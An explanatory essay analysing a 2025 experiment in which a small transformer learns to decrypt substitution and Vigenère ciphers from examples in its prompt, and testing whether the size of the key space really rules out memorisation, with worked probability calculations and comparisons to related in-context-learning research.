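# In-context learning or memorised training prompts? What the size of the key space and message space can show

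## The cipher experiment and the claim that memorisation cannot explain it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with the line "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a model such as GPT-3 can complete with "dog". But GPT-3's training text included plenty of French and English, so the model may have learned nothing from the two examples and only used them to identify which of its existing skills to apply. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call learning from the examples "task learning" and applying an existing skill "task retrieval", and they say the two are still hard to tell apart.

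One way to get a clearer answer is to train a small model from scratch on an artificial task, then test it on cases that its training cannot have included. Ciphers suit this well because even a simple one can have an enormous number of possible keys. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decrypt letters using examples in its prompt. It succeeded with keys that were not in its training data. They argue that memorisation cannot explain this success because there are far too many keys and messages to memorise. Their one-paragraph argument has two conclusions, which need different kinds of support.

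### Transformers, weights and prompts

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or single letters. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into later ones. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determines the results of these calculations.

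To set a network's weights, a training program runs the network on an example, checks what probability the network gave the correct next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls this shift a "bump". After many thousands of bumps, the network's output resembles the training data. Training from scratch means starting with random weights, which contain no information about English, ciphers or anything else.

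In-context learning means improving at a task through examples in the prompt, the sequence a trained model receives at test time, while the weights stay fixed. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) contrasts this with in-weights learning, where the weights change. The examples can improve the model's answers because they are part of the input and so affect every later step of the calculation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that for a transformer block, including the examples is mathematically equivalent to deleting them and slightly changing the block's weights. A correct answer can therefore depend on both the weights and the prompt, and the dispute over memorisation is about how much it depends on each.

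### Keys, messages and two old ciphers

In private-key encryption, two people share a secret key, which they use to scramble and unscramble messages. The readable message is the plaintext and the scrambled version is the ciphertext. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2nd edition, 2014), which Korrapati and colleagues cite, Katz and Lindell define a scheme by three procedures. The first draws a key *k* at random, the second encrypts a message *m* under that key, and the third decrypts. Decryption must undo encryption, so Dec*ₖ*(Enc*ₖ*(*m*)) = *m* for every key and every message. The key space is the set of all keys that the first procedure can produce, and the message space is the set of all plaintexts that the scheme accepts.

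The mono-alphabetic substitution cipher replaces each letter according to a table, called the key, which stays the same throughout the message and never gives two letters the same replacement. In a sample key from the textbook, h becomes K, e becomes D, l becomes O and o becomes F, so *hello* becomes KDOOF. There are 26 possible replacements for a, 25 remaining ones for b, and so on, which makes 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶ or roughly 2⁸⁸.

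The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position in the message. The key is a word, which the sender repeats until it is as long as the message. Each key letter stands for a shift, from 0 for a to 25 for z. Under the key *cab*, the letters of *hello* move by 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0 places and become JEMNO. The two l's become different letters, M and N. A keyword of length ℓ allows 26^ℓ keys, which is 17,576 for three letters and about 2¹⁵⁰ for the 32-letter keys in one of Korrapati and colleagues' experiments.

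A large key space guarantees protection only against an attacker who tries every key in turn. Katz and Lindell illustrate this with the substitution cipher. It has 26! keys, but newspaper readers can solve such puzzles because the most common symbol in the ciphertext probably stands for e. Both ciphers are trivial to break with a known-plaintext attack, in which the attacker also has matching pieces of ciphertext and plaintext.

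The model in the experiment gets exactly such pairs, so the task involves less codebreaking than the paper's title suggests. Listing which letter stands for which is easy. The interesting question is whether a network learns to do this, for any key, purely from being trained to predict letters.

### How the experiment worked

Each prompt alternates ciphertext and plaintext. If the message has letters *m*₁, *m*₂, … and their encrypted forms are *c*₁, *c*₂, …, the prompt is

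$$c_1, m_1, c_2, m_2, \ldots, c_l, m_l, c_{l+1}$$

and the correct output is $m_{l+1}$. For *hello* under the sample key, the prompt is K h D e O l O l F and the correct output is o. The capitals are only for the reader's benefit. The model's vocabulary has 26 tokens, the lower-case letters, so nothing except position distinguishes ciphertext from plaintext.

In this example, the second O is easy to decode because the pair O–l is already in the prompt, so copying the l is enough. F is harder because it is new. The earlier pairs rule out h, e and l, which already have replacements, leaving 23 candidates. Anyone who picks o is relying on knowledge of English.

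Korrapati and colleagues took their messages from OpenWebText, a large public collection of web pages, and kept only the letters a to z, with no spaces. Every prompt got its own random key. The paper describes the random draw in two incompatible ways. Its general method section defines the key as a whole number from 0 to 26, which would allow only 27 keys, but its section on the substitution cipher describes a uniform draw from all permutations of the alphabet. The second description is almost certainly correct, because if the number were a shift, a single pair would reveal the key and accuracy would jump at once. The model's accuracy instead climbed gradually as pairs accumulated.

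The network is a small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters, the same dimensions that Garg and colleagues used. Training began from scratch and ran for 20,000 steps on one graphics card. At each step the program sampled 64 random prompts and adjusted the weights once, for a total of 1.28 million prompts.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, takes in every position in the message. Let $P^j$ be the beginning of a prompt, with *j* complete pairs and then the next ciphertext letter, and let $M_\theta(P^j)$ be the output of the model with weights θ. The loss for one prompt is

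$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{j=0}^{l}\mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(P^j),\, m_{j+1}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct letter. The sum starts at *j* = 0, with one ciphertext letter and no examples at all. Under a random key that letter carries no information, and the best possible output is simply the frequencies of English letters. At the other end of the sum the model has *l* pairs to work from. One message thus gives practice on short prompts and long ones together.

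The loss counts only the model's predictions of plaintext letters, not of ciphertext. Using the pairs and knowing English both make the next plaintext letter easier to predict, so both lower the loss, and the formula does not separate their effects.

### Two decoders for comparison

Korrapati and colleagues compare the model with two simple programs. One, the lookup decoder, lists the pairs in the prompt. If the new ciphertext letter is on the list, the decoder returns its partner. Otherwise it returns a blank, which is always wrong. No method that relies on exact matches alone can do better.

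The letter-frequency decoder treats listed letters in the same way but fills each gap with the most common English letter that the prompt has not yet used. Norvig's *English Letter Frequency Counts* tallied about 3.6 trillion letters from Google's scanned books and found that e made up 12.5%, followed by t at 9.3%, a at 8.0% and o at 7.6%, with z last at 0.09%. For the F in KDOOF, the decoder skips e, which the prompt already pairs with D, and returns t, whereas a person would see "hell" and guess o.

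Crude as they are, these programs set a high bar. Suppose that letter *i* has frequency $p_i$ and that letters occur independently of one another. After *n* pairs, the chance that the next letter has already turned up, and hence the expected accuracy of the lookup decoder, is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

With Norvig's frequencies, this gives about 47% after 10 pairs, 90% after 50 and 96% after 100. Letters in real English are not independent, so the true figures will differ somewhat, but the curve will have the same shape. Plain copying produces a curve that climbs steeply as examples accumulate, so such a curve alone is not evidence of a more sophisticated process.

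On English text under the substitution cipher, the model's accuracy rose at about the same rate as both decoders'. Korrapati and colleagues describe it as "slightly better than both". They plot the comparison but give no numerical margin. They also write that accuracy was high on ciphertext letters that had not yet appeared in the prompt, but give no separate score for those letters.

That separate score would have been the most informative number in the paper. The lookup decoder is always right when a letter's pair is already in the prompt, so the model can beat it only on new letters. By the calculation above, new letters make up about half of the total after 10 pairs and a tenth after 50. The prompt helps with these only by ruling out plaintext letters that already have a partner. Because the key is a random table, the remaining plaintext letters are equally good candidates unless the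 model uses knowledge of English to choose between them. Korrapati and colleagues similarly take the result as a sign that the model goes beyond copying because it has learned how English letters are distributed. The model's small lead over the letter-frequency decoder could then come from context that a ranking of single letters leaves out, such as the fact that u nearly always follows q.

### The argument in steps

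Having reported the result, Korrapati and colleagues argue that memorisation of training prompts cannot account for it. Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

1. The substitution cipher has 26! ≈ 2⁸⁸ keys, so many that no key comes up twice in training.
2. The messages come from a large corpus, and no message or prompt repeats.
3. Training used more than 250,000 different prompts, each with its own independently drawn key.
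4. Therefore the model cannot have succeeded by directly memorising training prompts.
5. Therefore it has learned an algorithm, which uses the alternating pairs to build an internal representation of the key and then applies that representation to new ciphertext letters.

The figure in step 3, "more than 250,000", is oddly low given the 1.28 million prompts that the training settings imply, though the two are consistent. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because on either figure training used fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the possible keys. The reasoning follows an earlier argument by Garg and colleagues about a transformer trained on linear regression.

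Step 4 rules out one account of how the model works. Step 5 is a much stronger claim about what the model does instead. But steps 1 to 3 are only about the training data, and they would be just as true if the same training had produced a network that couldn't decrypt a single letter.

Together with the observed accuracy, the premises count against one explanation, that the model recalled the answer from an identical training prompt. It cannot have done so when the test prompt uses a fresh key, meaning a key that was not used to make any training prompt, because no training prompt then matches the test prompt exactly. But several other explanations remain possible, and the size of the key space is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

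One simple possibility that survives is that a network copies the partner of any letter already in the prompt and otherwise falls back on English letter frequencies stored in its weights. Such a network would hold no training prompts, so step 4 would be true of it. Whether it would count as having a decryption algorithm is partly a matter of taste. For a letter that has already appeared, copying is correct and no method is better. For the other letters, the network would rely on frequencies learned from the training text, which many people would call a kind of memory.

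The wording of step 5 obscures this. A representation of the key that the model builds from the pairs can only have entries for the letters in those pairs, except near the end, when so few possibilities remain that the model can work out the missing entries by elimination. When the model gets a new letter right before then, it must be using some other information, most likely its knowledge of English. Evidence for a general algorithm has to come from changing the test and measuring the effect on accuracy, as Korrapati and colleagues did with messages of random letters and with unfamiliar Vigenère key lengths.

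### Why an evaluator needs to know which conclusion holds

People who evaluate models usually want to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. An accuracy figure helps them do this only to the extent that they can explain what produced it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this problem as one of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a metric can be consistent and accurately reported and still fail to identify the capability the evaluator has in mind. In the cipher experiment, the metric is the share of letters the model decrypts correctly, and the capability is learning an unfamiliar cipher from examples.

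An evaluator who accepts only step 4 can conclude that the score does not come from recalling a stored prompt. More fresh keys on the same sort of English text should give much the same result, because the original test already used such keys and text. The result may not carry over to messages in Italian. A model that copies known pairs and uses its knowledge of English to guess the rest should do well on Italian once the prompt covers most of the alphabet, but noticeably worse when the prompt holds only ten pairs. The score would drop less for a model that worked out the frequencies of the new language from the prompt. The two models could still have identical scores on English text with fresh keys.

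## What "memorisation" can mean when every test key is new

Success on a fresh key shows that a model did not look up the answer in a stored copy of the same prompt. But a model trained on ciphers could still have stored whole keys, fragments of keys, statistics of the messages, or a decryption procedure that works only for the type of key it trained on. People could reasonably call any of these memorisation, and they lead to different predictions about fresh keys. Some of them also count as in-context learning, so a model can do both at once.

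### Learning in the weights and learning from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3. They describe training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop that takes place within a single sequence. In a footnote, they add that their terms are "intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a new task or recognises a pattern from its training.

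The use of "in-context learning" has since narrowed. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term for cases where a model appears to learn a new task from the prompt. A model that recognises a memorised key from a few pairs is learning in context by the original definition but not by the narrower one.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) devised separate tests for in-context and in-weights learning. They trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. When the ninth character also appeared among the first eight, the model could get the same label from either the context or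 its weights.

Chan and colleagues tested in-weights and in-context learning separately by removing one source of the answer at a time. To measure in-weights learning, they used sequences in which the ninth character did not appear among the first eight and kept the training labels, so the model could get the answer only from its weights. To measure in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and labelled them 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, so the answer was available only in the context.

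Drawing a new random key for every prompt has much the same effect as relabelling the characters, because a table of letters stored from an earlier prompt no longer helps. But the cipher test separates in-context learning from stored knowledge less well, because knowing English still helps the model guess. In the character test, nothing in the weights can improve a guess, since 0 and 1 are equally likely.

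### Five things a model might have stored

If a network had stored only its training prompts and their answers, a prompt with a new key would soon stop matching any of them as it grew longer. The very start of the prompt would usually still match, because one pair and a new ciphertext letter can take at most 26³ = 17,576 forms, and Korrapati and colleagues' 1.28 million training prompts would have covered nearly all of them. So recall could explain the first guess or two, but not accuracy that keeps rising over dozens of pairs. Such recall is not in-context learning either, because each extra example makes a match less likely.

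A list of whole keys would be more useful. The model could find the key on its list that fits the pairs in the prompt, then use it for every later letter, including letters the prompt has not shown. On a training key, this would beat any method that relies on the prompt alone. On a fresh key, the list soon fails, because only one key in 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22, about 7.9 million, agrees with any particular set of five pairs. Even a model with all 1.28 million training keys in its weights would usually have no candidate left after five different letters.

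Memorised fragments of keys are harder to rule out. In the Vigenère cipher, the natural fragment is one shift, such as "move every letter five places". A fresh keyword is a new arrangement of the same 26 shifts. If a model has stored what each shift does to the alphabet, one pair identifies the shift at that position in the keyword, and the model can then decrypt any other letter with the same shift. It will succeed on fresh keys, and it is learning in context because it has to get the arrangement from the prompt. In the substitution cipher, a fragment is a table entry, such as "O stands for l". Stored entries don't help the model beyond what it can copy from the prompt, because the keys are uniformly random and one entry gives no information about another except that two letters cannot share a replacement.

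A model that has memorised the statistics of the messages can use them under any key. Even with no pairs, a model that always guesses e will be right about one time in eight. More pairs do not improve that guess, so using the statistics alone is not in-context learning, although they can raise the accuracy of a model that also uses the pairs. The Vigenère experiment by Korrapati and colleagues shows how much they can add. With a random 32-letter key, the prompt has not yet revealed the shift for any of the first 32 letters, so the ciphertext letter carries no information and the model can only guess from the plaintext so far. On these letters, the model was much more accurate than the simple decoders when the messages were in English. When the messages were random letters, its accuracy fell to about that of a decoder that guesses e whenever it does not know the shift.

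The last candidate is a procedure that works only for the training family, the set of keys from which training drew. Korrapati and colleagues trained this model only on 32-letter keys, then tested it on shorter ones. With 16-letter keys, it reached high accuracy only after 32 pairs, twice as many as necessary. With 20-letter keys, it stayed near chance however many pairs it had. Reusing the shift from 32 places back would produce both results. A 16-letter key repeats exactly twice in 32 places, so this rule gives the right shift, but only after 32 pairs. A 20-letter key is at a different position after 32 places, so the rule gives the wrong shift 25 times out of 26. Korrapati and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to the 32-letter structure, but they did not look inside the network to check whether it follows this rule.

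Such a procedure decrypts under any new 32-letter key, and it needs the examples to do so. It therefore counts as in-context learning, even by the narrower definition. But it isn't general, and more tests with 32-letter keys would not reveal that.

### The memorising and generalising predictors

Two ideal predictors defined in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) make the difference between stored keys and a general method exact. They apply to any setting in which a hidden task generates each prompt. The memorising predictor assumes that the task is one of those used in training, while the generalising predictor assumes that it comes from the whole distribution from which the training tasks were sampled. Each predictor averages the predictions of all the tasks possible under its assumption, weighted by how well each task fits the prompt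 so far.

In one of their settings, each task is an urn that holds several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the model has to predict the next ball from those already drawn. The memorising predictor weights each training urn by the probability that it would have produced the balls drawn so far. The generalising predictor ignores the training urns. It adds one to the number of balls drawn of each type and turns the resulting counts into proportions. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had already worked out the same two predictors for linear regression.

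For a substitution cipher, the task is the key. Write *k*(*x*) = *c* when key *k* replaces plaintext letter *x* with ciphertext letter *c*. Let *S* be the set of stored keys, and assume for now that the messages are random letters and that training used every key in *S* equally often. Given some pairs and a new ciphertext letter *c*, the memorising predictor assigns to each plaintext letter *x* the probability

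$$M(x)=\frac{\text{number of keys in } S \text{ that fit the pairs and have } k(x)=c}{\text{number of keys in } S \text{ that fit the pairs}}$$

The generalising predictor uses the same fraction with all 26! permutations in place of *S*. No list is necessary to calculate it. If the prompt has shown *d* different letters with their partners, (26 − *d*)! permutations fit. Requiring that *x* also becomes *c* leaves (25 − *d*)! of them, provided that neither letter has a partner yet. The ratio is 1/(26 − *d*), so

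$$G(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the prompt pairs } c \text{ with } x\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if the prompt pairs } c \text{ or } x \text{ with another letter}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{26-d} & \text{if neither has a partner yet}\end{cases}$$

In words, the generalising predictor copies a letter it has already seen and otherwise spreads its guess evenly over the unused letters.

For English messages, both predictors multiply their value for each letter *x* by *q*(*x*), the probability of *x* given the plaintext so far, and rescale the results to add up to one. For the F in KDOOF, each of the 23 candidates has probability 1/23 if letters are random. If *q* is just the frequency of each letter in English, t gets about 12% and the correct answer, o, about 10%.

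Since *q* enters both formulas in the same way, a model's use of English is not evidence about whether it has stored keys. A model can store message statistics without storing keys, and vice versa.

### A four-letter alphabet

A four-letter alphabet makes the arithmetic short enough to do by hand. The plaintext letters are a, b, c and d, and the ciphertext letters are A, B, C and D. There are 4! = 24 keys. Suppose a model has stored three of them, BADC, BCDA and CDAB, where each key lists the replacements for a, b, c and d in order. The messages are random letters.

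| Pairs in the prompt | New letter | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | D | c 2/3, b 1/3 | 1/4 for each letter |
| B–a | B | a | a |
| B–a | D | c | b, c, d: 1/3 each |
| B–a, D–c | A | b, d: 1/2 each | b, d: 1/2 each |
| B–a, D–b | A | no stored key fits | c, d: 1/2 each |

One example is a prompt with the single pair B–a and the new letter D. Two stored keys, BADC and BCDA, turn a into B, and both turn c into D, so the memorising predictor assigns c a probability of 1. Six of the 24 possible keys turn a into B. D stands for b in two of them, c in two and d in two, so the generalising predictor assigns each of these letters a probability of 1/3.

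If the true key is one of the two stored keys, the memorising predictor is right, while the generalising predictor has only a one-in-three chance of being right. Four fresh keys also turn a into B, but the memorising predictor is wrong under all four, because only the stored keys turn both a into B and c into D.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the definition. A single contradictory pair eliminates a cipher key completely, whereas a surprising ball in the urn problem only makes an urn less likely. Once the pairs have eliminated every stored key, the formula for *M* becomes zero divided by zero, but a real network still has to produce some output.

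One repair is to assume that each pair has a small chance of being an error, so that stored keys lose weight with each mismatch but never disappear. After B–a and D–b, each of the three stored keys has matched one pair and missed the other, so all three have equal weight. If B now comes up again, the repaired predictor gives a probability of about two thirds to a and one third to d, although the prompt has already shown that B stands for a. A network that behaved like this would be easy to detect because its predictions on fresh keys would conflict with the prompt. The other obvious repair is to switch to copying when no stored key fits, which would make the network hard to tell apart, on fresh keys, from one that had never stored a key.

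### Three hard cases

If a model has stored all 24 keys, *S* is the complete set of permutations, so *M* and *G* are the same formula and give the same probabilities for every prompt. Such a model gets its answers from a memorised list, yet it generalises perfectly because the list contains every possible key. No behavioural test can distinguish it from a model that copies and eliminates, though examining its weights or internal calculations could.

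The two predictors can also agree on many prompts when the list is incomplete. For example, the list could contain only the 12 keys that an even number of swaps can produce from ABCD. Before the prompt shows any pairs, each plaintext letter is the answer under three of the 12 keys. After one pair, three keys remain, one for each unused letter. The predictions match those of the generalising predictor exactly until the prompt has shown two different pairs. The memorising predictor then has one key left and so only one candidate for the next letter, while the generalising predictor still has two. With 26 letters, the equivalent half of the key space would give identical predictions until the prompt had shown 24 different letters. Agreement on short prompts therefore cannot show whether a network is using such a list. Whether it has room for one depends on its storage capacity, the number of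 bits about its training data that its weights can hold.

By contrast, a model that only copies from the prompt, as the lookup decoder does, has stored no keys and no English. Some people would hesitate to call this learning, but it meets the general criterion for in-context learning in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024). The criterion is that earlier parts of a sequence help with later predictions in a way that the current input and its position alone could not. The paper also considers an even simpler task, in which a model has to reproduce a piece of information after a delay. It grants that this hardly seems to count as "learning", but classes it as a minimal form of in-context learning because a trained network can do it with inputs it has never seen.

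Copying is also most of what a predictor can do with the substitution cipher. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) distinguishes exemplar-based generalisation, which compares a new case directly with earlier ones, from rule-based generalisation, which applies a compact rule. A random substitution table has no rule that links one letter to another, so comparing exemplars is the right method. The generalising predictor improves on copying only by ruling out letters already matched. After B–a and D–c in the four-letter example, it gives b and d a half each for the letter A, whereas a pure copier with no other information gives all four letters a quarter. Exact copying makes errors in the Vigenère cipher because the same ciphertext letter can stand for different plaintext letters at different positions.

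The remaining case is a model that picks correctly among stored keys. When it is tested on those keys, its accuracy rises as it sees more pairs, so by the usual measures it is learning in context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token and on the 50th, which does not show where the improvement comes from. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) rate a model separately on whether it improves with examples and whether it performs well on new tasks. A model that picks among stored keys does the first but not the second. They call this combination task identification and found it as a distinct phase in their experiments.

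On a fresh key, the memorising predictor may get worse as it sees more examples. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes this effect with coins. When a network trained on sequences from a set of biased coins receives tosses of a fair one, its loss rises at first, because each head or tail makes some biased coin look more likely. The same effect appears in the four-letter example. If the true key is BDAC, D stands for b. The memorising predictor gives b a probability of 1/3 before it has seen any pairs and 0 after the correct pair B–a, while the generalising predictor's probability for b rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

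### Where the question has an answer

Two accounts of a model are distinguishable only by prompts on which they lead to different predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues' measure of where a trained network lies between the two predictors makes this explicit. If *h* is the network's output and *d* a distance between sets of predictions, their relative distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

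The measure is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one. It is undefined when the two predictors coincide, because *d*(*G*, *M*) is then zero. This is correct for the model with all 24 keys, where the data cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

Intermediate values are possible too. Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse a simplified model with a gate that chooses between an answer from the weights and an answer from the context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a network with four predictors, rather than two, on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends on the current one. Two of the predictors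 infer which training chain produced the sequence, and two use only the sequence itself. One of each kind counts single states, and the other counts pairs of neighbouring states.

For the cipher model, each rival explanation therefore needs its own test. Testing on fresh keys with many pairs distinguishes a list of training keys from the generalising predictor, provided that the model does not switch to copying when the list fails. To detect a list that the model uses only when one of the listed keys fits, an experimenter would have to return to training keys and check whether the model decrypts new letters better than *G* allows. Detecting reliance on English requires different messages, such as the Italian ones mentioned earlier. A procedure that works only for 32-letter keys matches a general Vigenère method on all 26³² such keys, so only changing the key length can distinguish them.

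## The argument from the size of the key space

A large key space counts most directly against the possibility that the model stored a list of whole training keys. Such a list cannot explain the model's success if the test key is new and stored keys don't help with new keys. The size of the key space, 26!, bears on the first condition, while the second depends mostly on how the program drew the keys.

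Korrapati and colleagues go straight from the absence of repeated keys to the conclusion that memorisation is infeasible, without making either point in quite this form. Garg and colleagues were more thorough and also worked out how well a model could do on a new task by using the closest match from its training.

### How likely a repeated key is

Suppose that the program draws every key uniformly and independently from the 26! possibilities. A test key then has one chance in 26! of matching any particular training key. With 1.28 million training prompts, the chance that it matches at least one of them is at most

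$$\frac{1.28\times 10^{6}}{4.0\times 10^{26}} \approx 3\times 10^{-21}.$$

A repeat somewhere within the training data is more likely than this, because any two prompts could share a key. Similarly, in a room of 23 people, there is about a 50% chance that at least two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match.

In general, *n* draws from *K* equally likely keys form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of any repeat is at most

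$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2K}.$$

The birthday bound overstates the chance of a repeat when repeats are common, because it counts a room with two matching pairs twice. For 23 people it gives 69%, but the true figure is 51%. When repeats are rare, the error is negligible. The 1.28 million prompts form about 8.2 × 10¹¹ pairs, and dividing by 26! gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Repeats become likely only when *n* approaches the square root of *K*. For the substitution cipher, that means about 2 × 10¹³ keys, some 16 million times as many as the training used. Programmers use the same rule when they need many independent streams of random numbers. *Upgrading PCG64*, part of the documentation for the Python library NumPy, applies it to streams that clash if they agree in 58 particular bits. Clashes become a risk at around 2²⁹ streams, the square root of 2⁵⁸.

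So if keys were drawn uniformly and independently, Korrapati and colleagues are right that no key came up twice. But their argument depends on whether the test keys appeared in training, not on whether training keys were repeated. A test key that appeared even once in training is not fresh, and one that never appeared is fresh however often other keys were repeated. Repeats within training matter separately, because they give a network more opportunities to memorise a key.

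### How close the best stored vector comes

In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the hidden task is a vector *w* of 20 numbers. Each example in a prompt pairs an input *x*, also 20 numbers, with the output *w*·*x*, the sum of the products of matching entries. The program draws the entries of *w* and *x* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After some examples, the model receives a new input and must predict its output. The error is the squared difference from the right answer, divided by 20, so a model that always answers zero has an average error of 1. After 40 examples, the trained transformer had an error of 0.0006.

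Training used 32 million prompts, 64 new ones at each of 500,000 steps, and each prompt had its own vector. Garg and colleagues first point out that the inputs of a 40-example prompt consist of 800 numbers, so the chance that any training prompt resembled the test prompt is "astronomically low". This parallels the claim that no cipher prompt repeats, but the model could still have stored the vectors themselves. A stored vector would only need to be close to the true one to give answers close to the right ones.

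They therefore asked how close the closest stored vector would be. Let *S* be the set of training vectors and *w*∗ a new one. If the model could somehow find the best vector in *S*, its expected error would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{w_*}\left[\min_{w\in S}\frac{\lVert w-w_*\rVert^2}{20}\right].$$

They estimated this by simulation, drawing 32 million vectors to serve as *S* and 500 more as tests. They found the nearest member of *S* to each test vector and averaged the errors. The mean over 20 repetitions was 0.216, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The transformer's error was more than 200 times smaller.

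Even the best of 32 million vectors is poor because the starting point is bad and improvement is slow. A randomly chosen stored vector has an expected error of 2, which is worse than always answering zero, and in 20 dimensions the nearest neighbour gets closer only very slowly as the list grows. Its squared distance shrinks roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −2/20, so reducing the error tenfold takes about ten billion times as many vectors. At that rate, bringing the error down to 0.001 would take something like 10³¹ vectors.

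Garg and colleagues also trained a model on prompts made from only 10,000 different vectors, with new inputs each time. Using the best of 10,000 stored vectors would give an error of 0.505 on new vectors, but this model's error was far lower, close to that of the model trained on 32 million. This is the more persuasive of the two results because the model could easily have memorised the list. The list would contain just 200,000 numbers, against the network's 9.5 million parameters, and each vector would have come up about 3,200 times in training.

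The calculation assumes that the model picks one stored vector and uses it unchanged. Combining several could do better, because any 20 linearly independent vectors, mixed in the right proportions, can produce every possible *w*∗ exactly. But the model would have to work out the proportions from the examples in the prompt, which is linear regression in different coordinates. A model that did this would use stored vectors, but it would also have an algorithm for learning new ones. So the calculation rules out looking up a vector, which is what most people would mean by memorisation here, but not every use of stored vectors.

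### Stored keys and a fresh cipher key

Korrapati and colleagues give no such calculation for ciphers, but the equivalents are short. On a fresh key, a list of all 1.28 million training keys soon runs out. After *d* different letters, the expected number of stored keys that still fit is

$$\frac{1{,}280{,}000}{26\times 25\times\cdots\times(27-d)}.$$

| Different letters shown | Share of all keys that fit | Stored keys expected to fit |
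|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1,280,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 26 | 49,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 650 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 15,600 | 82 |
| 4 | 1 in 358,800 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1 in 7,893,600 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1 in 165,765,600 | 0.008 |

The expected number falls below one at the fifth different letter. English text typically reaches that point within six or seven letters, so the list would run out very early in a prompt. But the model's accuracy kept rising long after that.

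The stored keys that still fit at that point don't help either. Suppose three of them fit the first four letters. They fit by coincidence, so their entries for the other 22 letters are unrelated to the fresh key. If the next ciphertext letter is new, each of the three has a one in 22 chance of decrypting it correctly, the same as a random guess among the unused letters.

This holds for any list and any number of pairs. Because the program drew the fresh key independently of the training keys, knowing the training keys gives no information about it. All the permutations that fit the prompt are equally likely, including any on the list, as the generalising predictor assumes. Therefore, no other predictor can have a lower expected loss on random keys, however many keys it has stored. The proof requires only that the keys are drawn uniformly and independently. It does not depend on the size of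 the key space, and would also work for an alphabet of four letters.

If the model could find the stored key closest to the fresh key, the two would usually agree on about nine of the 26 letters. Garg and colleagues considered the same case for vectors. Two random permutations of 26 letters agree on one letter on average, and the chance that they agree on exactly *k* letters is very nearly 1/(*e* × *k*!). Among 1.28 million stored keys, the expected number that agree with the fresh key is therefore about 13 for eight or more letters, 1.4 for nine or more, and 0.14 for ten or more.

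A key with nine correct entries out of 26 decrypts about 35% of random letters. The lookup decoder passes that level after 11 pairs and reaches 86% after 50. On English text, the best stored key could do somewhat better than 35% if its correct entries included common letters such as e and t, but copying also does better on English. The model also could not find this key from a short prompt, because the pairs only show which stored keys match the letters already seen, and for those letters the model could copy the answer.

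An approximate solution therefore helps less with the cipher than with regression. In regression, a vector close to the true one gives roughly the right output for every input, while a cipher key with nine correct entries still gives the wrong output for the other 17 letters.

The figures for the 32-letter Vigenère keys are very similar. After about five pairs, no key in a list of 1.28 million would still fit, and the best stored key would match a fresh one at about nine of the 32 positions. These calculations again assume that a model uses one stored key at a time, but in the Vigenère cipher it could also combine shifts learned from different keys.

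### When some keys are more likely than others

All of this assumes that every key is equally likely. If some keys come up more often than others, the number of possible keys overstates how hard it is to get a repeat. The effective size of the key distribution corrects for this. Let $p_k$ be the probability of key *k*. Two independent draws give the same key with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and the effective size is

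$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}.$$

For *K* equally likely keys this is *K*. For any other distribution over the same keys it is smaller, sometimes enormously so.

For example, in their last experiment, Korrapati and colleagues trained a model on Vigenère keys of different lengths, choosing the length of each key uniformly from 4 to 32 and then its letters at random. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁵ such keys, nearly all of them 31 or 32 letters long. But one prompt in 29 has a four-letter key, and there are only 456,976 of those, so each one is far more likely to appear than any given long key. Putting these probabilities into the formula gives an effective size of about 370 million.

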